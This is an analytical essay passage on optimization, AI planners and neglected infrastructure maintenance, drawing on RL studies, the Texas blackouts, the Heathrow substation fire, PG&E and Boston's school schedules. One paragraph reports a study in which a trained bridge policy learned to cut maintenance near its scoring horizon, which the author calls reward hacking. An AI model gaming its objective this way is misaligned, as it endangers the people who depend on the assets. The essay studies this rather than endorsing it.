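The strongest case for long-sighted planning comes from roads. Fard and Yuan (2025), in *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems*, trained a reinforcement-learning planner on a simulated city network of 68,800 pavement segments with a budget of $200 million a year for 20 years. Each year the planner could leave a segment alone, rehabilitate it for $20 to $40 per square meter or rebuild it for $150 to $200 per square meter. It was trained to maximize the segments' average condition, rated on a scale up to 10.

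The trained planner averaged 5.62 over the 20 years, compared with 5.46 for a linear program that optimized one year at a time and only 4.55 for a policy of always fixing the worst roads first. The worst-first policy spent nearly everything on rebuilding ruined roads, while fair roads decayed until they needed rebuilding too. The trained planner spent most of its first ten years' money on cheaper rehabilitation.

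About 85% of the improvement over worst-first came from the ordinary linear program, and the rest came from long-term learning. The trained planner trailed the linear program for the first four years, so a manager who compared them after three years would have dropped the one that did better in the long run. Fard and Yuan found that planning with every discount factor they tried, even 0.1 a year, eventually beat year-by-year optimization.

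This experiment's objective was road condition, and the money could go only to road repair. It is good evidence that an optimizer protects what its objective measures, but maintenance did not have to compete with new construction. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2024) came somewhat closer to a real agency's problem by modeling the roads and bridges of Hampton Roads, Virginia, under budget limits, federal and state performance standards and limits on risk. Its planner met the constraints and did considerably better than the policies now in use there. The state needs better plans because half of its bridges are past their intended service lives, and replacing them over 50 years would cost five times the expected funding.

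Redundancy is harder for these systems. Bhustali and colleagues built small systems of four components, gave each component its own learning agent, and compared the agents' costs with those of a near-perfect central plan. The agents' costs were on average only 0.3% higher when all four components had to work, but 10.3% higher when any one was enough. The agents still did better than the best simple rules. This weakness is worrying because redundancy keeps a network running through a shock.

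However, the agents did not all err toward neglect. Some repaired too much, some timed their inspections badly and some accepted too much risk. In the most redundant system, even the near-perfect plan maintained only two of the four components, and some of the learned policies maintained only one, so letting spare equipment decay can be the right answer to the problem as stated. The problem also had a discount factor of 0.8 per step, so a failure ten steps away counted about 11% as much as an immediate one.

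A strict rule against failures can matter more than how far ahead a planner looks. Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, had several planners maintain six machine bearings with one repair crew, using real records of bearings that had failed after 515 to 2,803 time steps. One planner searched only 20 steps ahead but had to reject any plan that included a failure. Its schedules had no failures, whatever penalty the researchers set for them. The reinforcement-learning agents counted failure as a cost instead. Their schedules cost less when the penalty was low, but still let some bearings fail when it was high.

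Lee and colleagues blame much of this on discounting, because the agents tend to do no maintenance when bearings last longer than the period in which the discount factor gives costs much weight. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a failure 515 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its cost. Multiplying the penalty during training had almost no effect. Requiring the agent to act when any bearing had less than a quarter of its life left worked better but was expensive, and the agent still did not match the planner with the strict rule.

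The cost formula probably explains some of the neglect too. It adds 1 for each step that a bearing runs, 25 for each repair and a one-time penalty if the bearing fails, but it doesn't count the value of the bearing's work. Keeping the shortest-lived bearing running for all 8,000 steps costs about 8,400. Leaving it broken after it fails costs 515 plus the penalty, so at a penalty of 5,000 neglect costs about a third less and is the correct choice under the formula. At the highest penalty, 10,000, upkeep costs less, and failures look more like mistakes in learning.

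Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, found the short-horizon problem in a policy for three simulated bridges. The policy earned a reward for each year all the bridges stood, minus what it spent. The chance that a bridge would fail within 20 years was 3.55%, although a plan with no risk was possible. The chance of ever running out of money was about one in a million, but unspent money lapsed every four years, so the savings did not help protect the bridges.

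Gross then gave the policy a false date, so that it always acted as if the last four years had begun. The chance of failure rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to save on maintenance near the end, because a collapse after year 20 would not affect its score. Gross calls this reward hacking. Neglect scores best over periods shorter than five years for the same reason. The deterioration rates in this study were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about real bridges.

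### Failures outside the model

All these tools need someone to state what can go wrong and how often. If a spare transformer costs $2 million a year and an outage without it would cost $100 million, the spare is worth buying when the chance of needing it is above 2% a year. If the utility's records show no failures in 20 years, the simplest estimate of the annual risk is zero, and a planner that uses that estimate will never buy the spare. A similar calculation can justify lean inventories in other industries.

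But 20 years without a failure is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true risk were 14% a year, such a run would still happen about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is close to 14%. Within that range, the spare could be worth anything from nothing to $14 million a year. Bringing the upper bound below 2% would take 149 years without a failure.

A utility with 150 similar transformers collects 150 transformer-years of records in a single year. Pooling those records is sensible for failures caused by age or manufacturing faults, but it works badly for storms because all the transformers went through the same year of weather. If that year was mild, the records contain little evidence about storm damage.

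The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show both problems, a range that was too narrow and failures with a common cause. The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had planned for extreme winter demand of about 67,000 MW. It later estimated that demand would have reached about 77,000 MW if it had not cut customers off.

The failure of supply was larger. According to T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event*, 51,173 MW of generating capacity was unavailable at the worst moment. The weather accounted for 27,472 MW of that, nearly three times the error in the demand figure. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) counted 1,045 generating units in the region that broke down, ran at reduced output or failed to start, 604 of them gas-fired. US gas production fell by 28% in less than two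 weeks.

N-1 offers little protection when a single cause stops several plants. If two gas plants each fail on 5% of very cold days, and their failures are independent, they fail together on only 0.25% of those days. If both fail because the same gas wells freeze, they fail together on 5% of those days. In February 2021, ERCOT had to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) puts the forced cuts at 23,418 MW, the largest in US history. They left over 4.5 million Texans without electricity, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* (2021).

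Another argument is that optimization creates fragility of its own. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied a model forest on a 32-by-32 grid in the late 1990s. A spark burns every tree connected to the place it lands. The designer can leave gaps as firebreaks, and wants as many trees as possible left standing on average. The best designs are densely planted, with many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. They save over 90% of the grid's possible trees, far more than a random forest can.

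These forests are also "hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations". One misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start landing evenly across the forest, they reach the large unprotected blocks, and big fires become more common than small ones. A random forest wastes more trees, but small changes like these don't affect its fires. Carlson and Doyle saw the same combination in power grids, which survive most disturbances but can suffer huge cascading failures from small causes. They stressed that the forest was not a realistic model of any particular system.

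Suppose a utility has four repair crews and two regions, and a storm outage lasts 12 days divided by the number of crews in the region. Region A gets 90% of storms. The optimized plan puts three crews in A and one in B, so the average outage lasts 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 days, a fifth less than the 6 days under an even split. If the weather changes and B starts getting 90% of storms, the average rises to 11.2 days under the optimized plan but stays at 6 under the even split.

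### Planning for errors in the model

Modelers can accept all of this and still argue for optimization. People set the demand figure in Texas, and a committee without a computer would have prepared no better for a freeze it didn't expect. Planners could have imagined such a freeze, since extreme cold had also hit the power system in 2011, as Rich Glick, then FERC's chair, pointed out in a quote published by American City & County. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) called for stronger rules on preparing for cold weather, which a modeler would call adding a constraint. Better preparation seems to have helped in the winter storms of early 2026, when operators avoided planned blackouts.

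Statisticians also know how to avoid the mistake of estimating zero risk. If the utility starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 20 years without a failure bring the expected rate down to 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. That is above 2%, so the planner buys the spare. This starting assumption is much too pessimistic for transformers, and one based on other utilities' records would be better, but either is safer than treating the risk as zero because no failure has happened yet.

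Robust optimization addresses the crew problem by choosing the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the utility believes only that A's share of storms is between 70% and 95%. Outages last 6.4 days in the worst case under the optimized plan and 6 days under the even split, so the utility would choose the even split. If A's share is actually 90%, outages last 1.2 days longer per storm than under the optimized plan. Carlson and Doyle describe the same remedy in their forest model, where a design that accepts less than the highest yield can tolerate flaws and extra sparks.

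Testing can also catch some faults before a planner controls anything. Gross's method converts a trained policy into a model of every situation the policy could reach and computes the exact chance of a bad outcome. It revealed the neglect near year 20 and showed that the policy gave more weight to the first bridge than to the third, even when the third was in the worst condition. Engineers can then change the reward, retrain the policy and run the check again. The guarantee covers only the modeled bridges, so the test will miss any cause of collapse that the simulator leaves out.

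The most serious weakness in the case for optimization is probably that the plan protects only against the kinds of failure someone has listed. A larger Γ protects against more failures of those kinds, but not against frozen gas wells if nobody listed them. A language-model agent might help add missing kinds, since its training text includes many accounts of past disasters, though it would recall the famous ones more easily.

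The protection also reduces the output that the utility can report. The N-1 rule keeps 40 MW of customers waiting at the substation, and Fard and Yuan's planner needed four years to overtake the shortsighted one. A utility will accept lower output only if the people who set its budget and targets allow it to.

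## The view that budgets and institutions cause the neglect

The people who set a utility's budget and targets often reward output over upkeep, and on this view their choices explain most of the neglect. Engineers postponed maintenance long before AI planners existed. If a board judges its managers on megawatts connected, the managers will pass that target to whoever draws up the plan. Engineers and an AI system would then both leave the old transformer in place, and so would a more capable AI system. Models for optimizing maintenance have existed for decades, so a lack of good calculations can't explain much of the problem.

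### How numbers shift people's choices

People tend to favor things that can be counted, even when nobody gives them a target. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants. They registered their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterward.

In nearly all the experiments, participants chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared as words, icons or a bar graph. The options stayed the same, so people with stable preferences should have chosen the same way in both versions. For example, one hotel cost $100 and had 3 stars, and another cost $400 and had 5. The expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6% of participants when the ratings were numbers and the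 prices were rows of cash symbols, but by 33.0% when the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars.

The table gives the results of the eight main experiments. Each row shows how many people chose the named option.

| Option | Its stronger attribute was the number | Its weaker attribute was the number | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated hotel | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
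| Better-connected conference site | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker with better math score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity with better finances (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Park with greater community benefit | 84.1% | 75.0% | 9.1 |
| Charity with better finances (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

The promotion experiment also had versions that gave both attributes as numbers or both as words. The employee more likely to advance got 27.9% of the choices with numbers and 32.7% with words, a difference that could easily be chance. So the distortion came from mixing the two forms. A utility could avoid it by describing the connection and the transformer both in numbers or both in words.

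In the hiring experiment, participants earned money according to how well their chosen worker did in a trivia game. Math scores predicted trivia performance better than scores in a game about angles did. Participants who saw the angle scores as numbers earned 6% less than those who saw the math scores as numbers.

Chang and colleagues think people favor the numerical attribute mainly because numbers are easier to compare. They tested this with two proposed parks, one with more benefit to the community and one with greater efficiency. The 9.1-point gap in the table comes from participants who saw round scores, 75/100 and 25/100. When other participants saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92, the preference for the numerical attribute disappeared and even reversed slightly. Of these participants, 72.7% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 78.4% did when efficiency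 was.

The effect was also stronger in people who said they were comfortable with numbers. In the national sample, each extra point on a six-point comfort scale added about 10 points to the gap. Actual skill with numbers made no significant difference. Engineers and finance officials are probably very comfortable with numbers, so their training might not protect them from the effect.

The researchers found little support for several other explanations. Putting a number on an attribute did not make participants think it was more important, and the effect persisted when the number was a vague range. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, it also persisted when participants had to pause for ten seconds. In another experiment, 77.6% of participants recognized that the two options differed by the same amount on both attributes, yet the group still favored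 the numerical attribute.

Most of the participants were online workers paid about 32 cents for a two-minute survey, and none were power grid operators. The experiments also gave them equally good information about both attributes, whereas a real utility knows its megawatts precisely and its failure risks only roughly. It can be reasonable for a utility to give some extra weight to the better-known figure.

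### Why public bodies and utilities postpone upkeep

Institutions also encourage neglect. In the earlier example of an aging asset, neglect produced more output over any period shorter than five years. Many mayors serve four-year terms, and ministers often leave a post sooner, so they may be gone before the losses outweigh the gains. Officials can also hold an opening ceremony for a new bridge, whereas repairing an old one draws a few weeks of complaints about lane closures.

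Voters seem to reinforce this neglect. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

Budget rules can make neglect cheaper for whoever makes the decision. Governments usually keep a capital budget for building things separate from an operating budget for running them, and many can borrow only for capital spending. Routine maintenance usually comes out of the operating budget, where it competes with wages. Grants can add to the incentive to neglect maintenance. Suppose a national grant pays 80% of the cost of a new bridge and nothing toward upkeep. A city could keep its old bridge in service for $6 million of its own money, or let it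 decay and replace it for $25 million, of which the city would pay $5 million. The city saves $1 million by neglecting the bridge, and the country spends an extra $19 million. US federal highway aid has a milder version of this problem. It typically covers 80% of an eligible project and pays for some preventive work, but it doesn't cover routine maintenance.

A regulated utility can face a similar choice. If its regulator lets it profit from capital investment but only recover its operating costs, the utility earns more by replacing equipment than by maintaining it. Between price reviews, it may also keep some of the money it doesn't spend on maintenance. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has tried to weaken the first incentive by combining capital and operating spending in a single allowance.

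The resulting backlogs are large. The US Government Accountability Office put the federal government's deferred maintenance and repairs at $370 billion in fiscal year 2024, more than double the 2017 figure. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that the backlog on government property was at least £49 billion. These totals mostly cover buildings such as barracks, schools and hospitals rather than grids or railways, and some of the growth reflects higher building costs. Still, they show that people can neglect maintenance on a huge scale without AI. Even a good model doesn't remove the pressure on the people who use it, as analysts on the New York fire project learned when the city needed to save money.

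### The transformer that closed Heathrow

Shortly before midnight on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The whole substation went out of service, 71,655 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed. In its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, traced the fire to a bushing, an insulated connector that carries current into the transformer. Moisture had probably got into the bushing and caused a short circuit.

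The owner, National Grid, had evidence of this moisture from July 2018, when oil from the same bushing gave a reading in the worst category. Under the company's own guidance, such a reading meant "an imminent fault", and the transformer had to stay out of service until staff replaced the bushing or took other precautions. Staff recorded the reading, but nobody took those steps in the more than six years before the fire.

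Several later opportunities passed. National Grid introduced a clearer oil-sampling procedure in December 2020 but didn't ask staff to go back over old results. It also postponed the transformer's basic maintenance three times:

- In October 2021, it gave priority to riskier work elsewhere.
- In October 2022, a neighboring transformer developed a problem.
- In September 2024, a defect at another substation meant that the grid couldn't spare North Hyde.

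Basic maintenance didn't include sampling the bushings, but NESO thought the outage would have given staff a chance to do it. In the meantime, National Grid surveyed the transformer every three months for heat and radio interference. These checks couldn't detect moisture, though they might have picked up its effects. The last survey, in December 2024, found nothing wrong, and the next was due three days after the fire started.

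National Grid's summary figures looked good. The North Hyde transformer had an end-of-life score of 12.7, where 100 means it needs replacing. The score left out bushings because staff can replace them separately. National Grid also aimed to keep 85% of its equipment within the normal maintenance cycle, and in May 2025 it had 697 of its 805 transformers, or 87%, on schedule. That target treats all overdue transformers the same, whether they are in good condition or about to fail. A human or AI planner working only from these two figures would have left the North Hyde transformer alone.

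But the case supports the institutional view only partly. The moisture had been measured, and the reading was alarming. NESO blamed ineffective controls, and the delays had more to do with a lack of slack in the network than with a lack of money. A simple program that searched the records for worst-category readings without a follow-up repair could have flagged the problem in 2018, so in that respect a better planner might have made a big difference.

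After the fire, Ofgem called for an independent audit of critical substations. The consultancy DNV (2025) inspected 20 of them and found National Grid's practices broadly sound. The company had deferred 10.8% of required jobs, within its own limit of 15%. It had taken only 72.8% of bushing oil samples on time, compared with 93.8% of samples from transformers' main tanks. DNV expected the bushing figure to be lower because those samples require an outage.

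DNV also found that National Grid set no due dates for jobs that staff ordered after finding a fault. The company could therefore report what share of its routine work was on time, but not whether it was fixing known faults on time. Ofgem's remedy was largely more measurement. In its *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026), published in March 2026, it asked for target dates for defects, performance indicators for deferred work and a plan to improve bushing tests.

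Ofgem also opened an enforcement case, *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc*, to examine whether the company broke the law or its license conditions at North Hyde. Opening the case did not mean Ofgem had found a breach. In a separate case, Ofgem (2026) announced that the company would pay £20 million after license failures at Harker, a substation in Cumbria.

### Tree clearing in California

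Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, entered bankruptcy in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires in its territory. In 2020 it cleared vegetation along more than 1,800 miles of power line on 161 circuits. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) found that less than 5% of this work was on the 20 circuits that PG&E itself had ranked as riskiest (*Resolution M-4852*, 2021). Dividing the miles equally among all 161 circuits would have put about 12% of the work on those 20. In April 2021 the commission placed the company under enhanced oversight (CPUC, 2021).

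PG&E's *PSPS Local Progress Update by County* reports tree clearing in line miles, next to a target for the year. A mile of steep forest probably takes longer to clear than a mile beside a road, so a mileage target would give crews a reason to do the easy miles first. CPUC's decision documents where the work went and orders PG&E to explain why, but it doesn't establish that the target had this effect.

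The rankings were also unreliable. CPUC's *Audit of PG&E's Implementation of their Enhanced Vegetation Management Program in 2020* (2021) describes three lists that the company supplied between September 2020 and January 2021. The circuit at the top of the first list was 63rd on the other two. The second list averaged five equally weighted scores, for wildfire, capacity, reliability, safety and the deliberate power cuts that PG&E uses to prevent fires. The auditors thought the safety scale was reversed.

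Suppose each score runs from 0 to 100, with 100 the most dangerous. Circuit A scores 100 for wildfire and safety and 20 for the other three, and circuit B scores 40 for everything. A averages 52 and B averages 40, so A comes first. Mistakenly reversing the safety scale turns A's 100 into 0 and B's 40 into 60. A now averages 32 and B averages 44, so the crews go to the safer circuit, and an AI planner using this formula would repeat the mistake every time.

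However, PG&E didn't closely follow its rankings, whether good or bad. Only 92 miles of the year's work were on the top 20 circuits of the January list. A planner that mechanically worked down any of the company's lists would have come closer to what CPUC wanted than PG&E's managers did.

The regulator's pressure seems to have had some effect. Daily Energy Insider's *Pacific Gas & Electric takes steps to improve enhanced vegetation management* reported that PG&E officials accepted that the findings matched earlier concerns from CPUC and a federal monitor. In December, CPUC determined that the company had completed the required corrective actions (CPUC, 2022). This is modest evidence for the institutional view, since the company changed its practices under new rules, though completing the actions doesn't prove that the lines became safer.

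### Benefit-cost ratios at the UK Treasury

Governments have a similar problem with the benefit-cost ratio, which includes only the benefits that someone has priced. The ratio is a project's estimated benefits divided by its costs, so a flood barrier that costs £50 million and prevents £150 million of damage has a ratio of 3.

The Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for judging spending proposals, tells officials to consider this ratio along with a project's purpose and its unpriced effects. A Treasury review in 2020 found that officials relied on the ratio too heavily. The Treasury revised the manual, but the *Green Book Review 2025* still found too much emphasis on the ratio. The Treasury promised a shorter, clearer edition for 2026 that would say explicitly that the Green Book does not endorse any arbitrary minimum ratio. It also planned a new kind of business case that assesses related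 projects in one area together, because a railway station and the housing around it may each look like poor value when assessed alone.

The repeated finding suggests that changing the written rules is not enough. A business case typically puts a single ratio beside many pages of prose about strategy and risk. This is much like the mixture of numbers and words that swayed participants in Chang and colleagues' experiments. An AI planner that read the whole manual might follow it more faithfully than busy officials do. But if a department gave the planner only a column of ratios to rank, the prose would have no influence on the ranking.

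### Whether AI would apply the same targets more rigidly

The main weakness of the institutional view is that an AI planner can inherit its targets from people and still apply them faster and more consistently than people would, with less correction by staff.

Some of the corrections engineers make to scores are valuable. DNV found one circuit breaker at National Grid with a worse end-of-life score than the company's policy allowed. Engineers had raised the score because of a known problem with that family of equipment, and the company had reviewed and approved the exception. Software that strictly enforced the limit would have rejected the score. Suppose a utility's scoring rule wrongly passes over 100 dangerous transformers, and engineers who know the sites rescue 30 of them. If an AI planner replaces the engineers and follows the rule exactly, the number of neglected transformers rises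 from 70 to 100, even though the rule hasn't changed.

In the experiments, people gave an attribute less weight when it was described in words, but they still considered it. Such an attribute would have no effect on a mathematical optimizer, though it might still influence a language-model agent.

Scale also makes errors worse. Ten regional offices will probably misread a bad rule in different ways, and some will ignore it. One AI planner serving all ten regions repeats the same error in each, and it can revise every region's plan before an inspector has visited any of them.

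But human discretion doesn't reliably favor safety. At North Hyde, staff failed to apply a rule that would probably have prevented the fire, and PG&E left more of the dangerous work undone by departing from its rankings. A consistent planner is also easier to audit. CPUC first asked PG&E for its tree-clearing ranking in July 2020, and six months later the regulator was still trying to find out which model the company had used. With a planner that kept proper logs, CPUC could have rerun the year's decisions under a different target and seen what changed.

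Which effect is larger depends on whether staff improve on the metric more often than they make things worse, and neither case settles that.

### What a fair comparison would need

Giving engineers and an AI planner the same budget, files and instructions is only a start. To separate the effect of the target from the effect of the planner, researchers would have to test both with an output target and without one. Suppose they use 100 cases in which replacing the transformer is the better buy, and count how often each planner wrongly chooses the connection. These figures are invented:

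| Planner | No output target | Output target |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 | 40 |
| AI planner, if targets explain the neglect | 10 | 40 |
| AI planner, if it follows targets more rigidly | 10 | 80 |

The institutional view predicts the second row, and the objection predicts the third. If the third row is correct and researchers test only with a target, they would find 40 errors by the engineers and 80 by the AI system. They might then blame the AI system alone, even though it does as well as the engineers when nobody sets a target.

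The human planners should be experienced engineers with enough time to study the files. Researchers should also use Chang and colleagues' method of switching which attribute appears as a number, to tell a preference for throughput from a preference for numbers. If a planner favors the transformer once its failure risk is the only figure on the page, the problem is how the utility presents its information.

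The comparison should cover the plans a utility would carry out after its usual reviews. An AI planner that writes poor first drafts may do less harm than one that writes good drafts, if engineers check every line of the poor drafts but stop checking the good ones. Researchers should therefore record every change reviewers make and whether it improved the plan.

Some of the cases should resemble North Hyde, with a reassuring summary score and one bad reading in an old file. An AI planner that reads every file might do better than engineers on these cases, but one that receives only the summary score would miss the fault.

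## The view that some values cannot be written into an objective

A test that counts a planner's wrong choices needs a right answer for each case. Engineers can work out the right answer for a decision about a transformer from failure rates and the cost of a blackout. But some things people want from infrastructure have no agreed value, and on this view no formula could supply one. Adding more terms to the objective function would then not help, because the mistake is ranking every plan on a single scale.

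### Problems that nobody can finish defining

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), by two Berkeley professors, one of design and one of city planning, is the classic statement of this view. It contrasts "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. A chess problem is tame because the player knows the aim and can tell when the problem is solved, while choosing where to put a freeway is wicked.

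"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems. The first is that such problems have no definitive formulation, because how people describe the problem depends on the solution they have in mind. Suppose a district keeps running short of power. An engineer may blame too few power lines, an insulation expert may blame drafty houses, and a resident may blame the city for letting a data center move in. Each description calls for different data and a different objective.

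Wicked problems also have no natural stopping point, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They can't do a trial run either, since a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it.

Rittel and Webber applied this to optimization. A model needs a set of possible plans, some constraints and a measure of performance. They argued that choosing these is "the wicked part of the problem" and very likely matters more than searching for the best plan. They doubted that a diverse society has any objective measure of its total welfare. They wanted planning to work as an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution.

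Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, reached a similar conclusion about systems analysis, a family of methods that US agencies had borrowed from military and space programs. In *Futurology and the future of systems analysis* (1972), she concluded that the techniques were not "appropriate to deal with problems which are essentially human and social". A missile program has a client who can state its mission, but people disagree about what a welfare office is for, and an analyst who needs numbers will tend to study whatever the office already counts.

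Russell Ackoff helped establish operations research, the discipline of mathematical planning, as an academic field. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, Ackoff (1979) attacked its idea of optimization. He argued that circumstances keep changing, so an optimal plan soon becomes outdated and may then do worse than the rougher practice it replaced. Optimization also leaves out preferences about how things are done, as opposed to what they achieve. Managers face "messes", his word for systems of interacting problems. In a passage quoted on the website WIST (2015), he argued that a partial solution to the whole mess is better than complete solutions to its separate parts.

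Ackoff predicted the demise of operations research several times, and the field survived. In a column from INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, an analyst recalls asking him how far to trust a doctor who pronounced the same patient dead three times, ten years apart. But the field's survival doesn't show that its plans last. Faster computers are a better answer to Ackoff, since a planner can now recompute many plans whenever demand changes. But people who have arranged their lives around the old plan must then change them.

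### Goods with no common scale

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a city can run a rail line through an old neighborhood or spend $25 million more to go around it. Some people will think that neither route is better, because money and a neighborhood's continuity are too different to compare. If the routes were equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But making the direct route $1 million cheaper probably wouldn't make it better in these people's view, so the routes aren't equal either.

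No single objective function can represent that judgment. Such a function gives each route a number, so if neither route scores higher, their scores are equal. The $1 million saving must then make the direct route score higher.

Skeptics reply that one route may be better even if people can't tell which, and that is hard to rule out. Another reply is that a planner could use several objective functions and prefer a plan only when they all agree. If reasonable people value the neighborhood's continuity at anything from $10 million to $60 million, the planner would return both routes if sparing the neighborhood cost an extra $25 million or $26 million. If it cost an extra $70 million, the planner would choose the direct route. This reproduces the judgment well, but people have to choose the range, and they still have to pick a route when the planner returns both.

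Other goods are hard to price for a different reason. A hydroelectric scheme in New Zealand diverts water from the Whanganui River, which the Māori tribes along the river regard as an ancestor. New Zealand's parliament recognized the river as a legal person in 2017. To the tribes, someone who asks how many megawatts would make up for diverting an ancestor has misunderstood what the river is. Raz similarly noted that people express friendship partly by refusing to put a price on it.

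Consent is something people do, rather than an amount. Even if a planner correctly predicted that 90% of a village would accept a new power line, the village would not have agreed to it.

### What the foresters counted

The best-known historical example is in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James Scott. In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber. Their foresters measured sample trees, estimated the volume of wood and planned how much to cut each year. Villagers also took fodder, firewood, food and medicinal plants from the forest, but the foresters' tables left these out.

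Foresters then remade the forest to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of trees of the same age, often Norway spruce, which were easier to count, cut and sell. The first generation grew very well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. The second often grew much worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. Because the trees took about 80 years to mature, the damage took around a century to become clear. Foresters later put up nest boxes and brought in ants and spiders to replace some of what their predecessors had removed.

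The loss of timber was a failure of forecasting. The objective counted timber, so a planner who understood the soil and looked two generations ahead would have kept more of the old forest. Even a perfect forecast of timber would have left out the villagers' losses of firewood and fodder, but an official could have put a reasonable price on those. The case is therefore better evidence that leaving attributes out of an objective does harm than that some values cannot be written into one.

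### Buses and bells in Boston

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on both a fairly tame problem and a wicked one for Boston's public schools. The district drew its bus routes by hand until the team won a competition to improve them. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a program that assigns students to stops within walking limits and links the stops into trips. For each school, the program prepares several sets of trips, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can go from one school to the next with little wasted time.

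The program needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. The district removed only 50 buses in the fall of 2017 to smooth the transition, which saved almost $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The modelers also added slack by hand, making buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school even though unloading might take only three minutes.

The next problem was when each school should start. One bus can serve several schools if their start times are staggered, so the schedule affects the number of buses. If school S starts at time t(S), the model minimizes:

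Σ c(S, t(S)) + Σ c(S, t(S), S′, t(S′))

The first sum penalizes bad times for individual schools, such as a high school starting before 8:00. The second covers pairs of schools and penalizes times at which their bus trips fit together badly. Officials set the weights. Public consultation had produced four goals:

- later starts for high schools
- earlier finishes for elementary schools
- priority for schools with many special-needs students
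- transportation savings to spend in classrooms

The district also wanted to achieve these goals fairly.

The four goals of the Boston plan covered much more than throughput. The plan would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020), in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, estimated that it would have saved another $12 million a year. But 85% of schools would have had new start times, with a median change of one hour, and none of the four goals limited how far a school's start time could move.

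The school committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017, and the district published the new times soon after. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Seventeen elementary schools faced shifts of two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

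*Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) reports that the modelers noticed most critics at a packed committee meeting came from wealthier areas. But the Boston branch of the NAACP also objected. It argued that parents of color were more likely to have low-wage jobs that gave them little freedom to plan around a school day ending at 1:15 or 1:55. After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost over $700 a month.

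People also disagreed about whether the plan was fair. The Regulatory Review reports that about 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour. Under the old schedule, the highest share was 39%, among white students. QUEST, a parents' group, instead concluded from the district's equity analysis that every group would lose places in that hour. It asked whether a plan is good just because it spreads hardship evenly. Equal start times can also burden families unequally, since a 1:15 finish is much harder for a parent with a fixed shift than for one who can work from home.

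On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang dropped the new start times. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he admitted "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes and the old start times, most of which dated from 1990. Nobody had optimized the old schedule, and it was out of date because the district was supposed to rotate the times every five years but never did. Under it, poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

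In 2019 the modelers still described optimization as a way to decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" instead of giving in to special interests. They thought they could add the families' concerns to the model as further objectives. Two of them later took a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. In their paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, they write that earlier reforms used state-of-the-art optimization but failed because of policy issues.

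Arthur Delarue, one of the modelers, told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that in San Francisco the team looked for "good enough" schedules instead of the best one. Officials ticked constraints in a spreadsheet and saw new options in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved. These results are encouraging, but the comparison with Boston is imperfect because a new state law required later starts, and students were still learning from home when officials chose the times, so families had fewer routines to disrupt.

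### Prices, surveys and protected minimums

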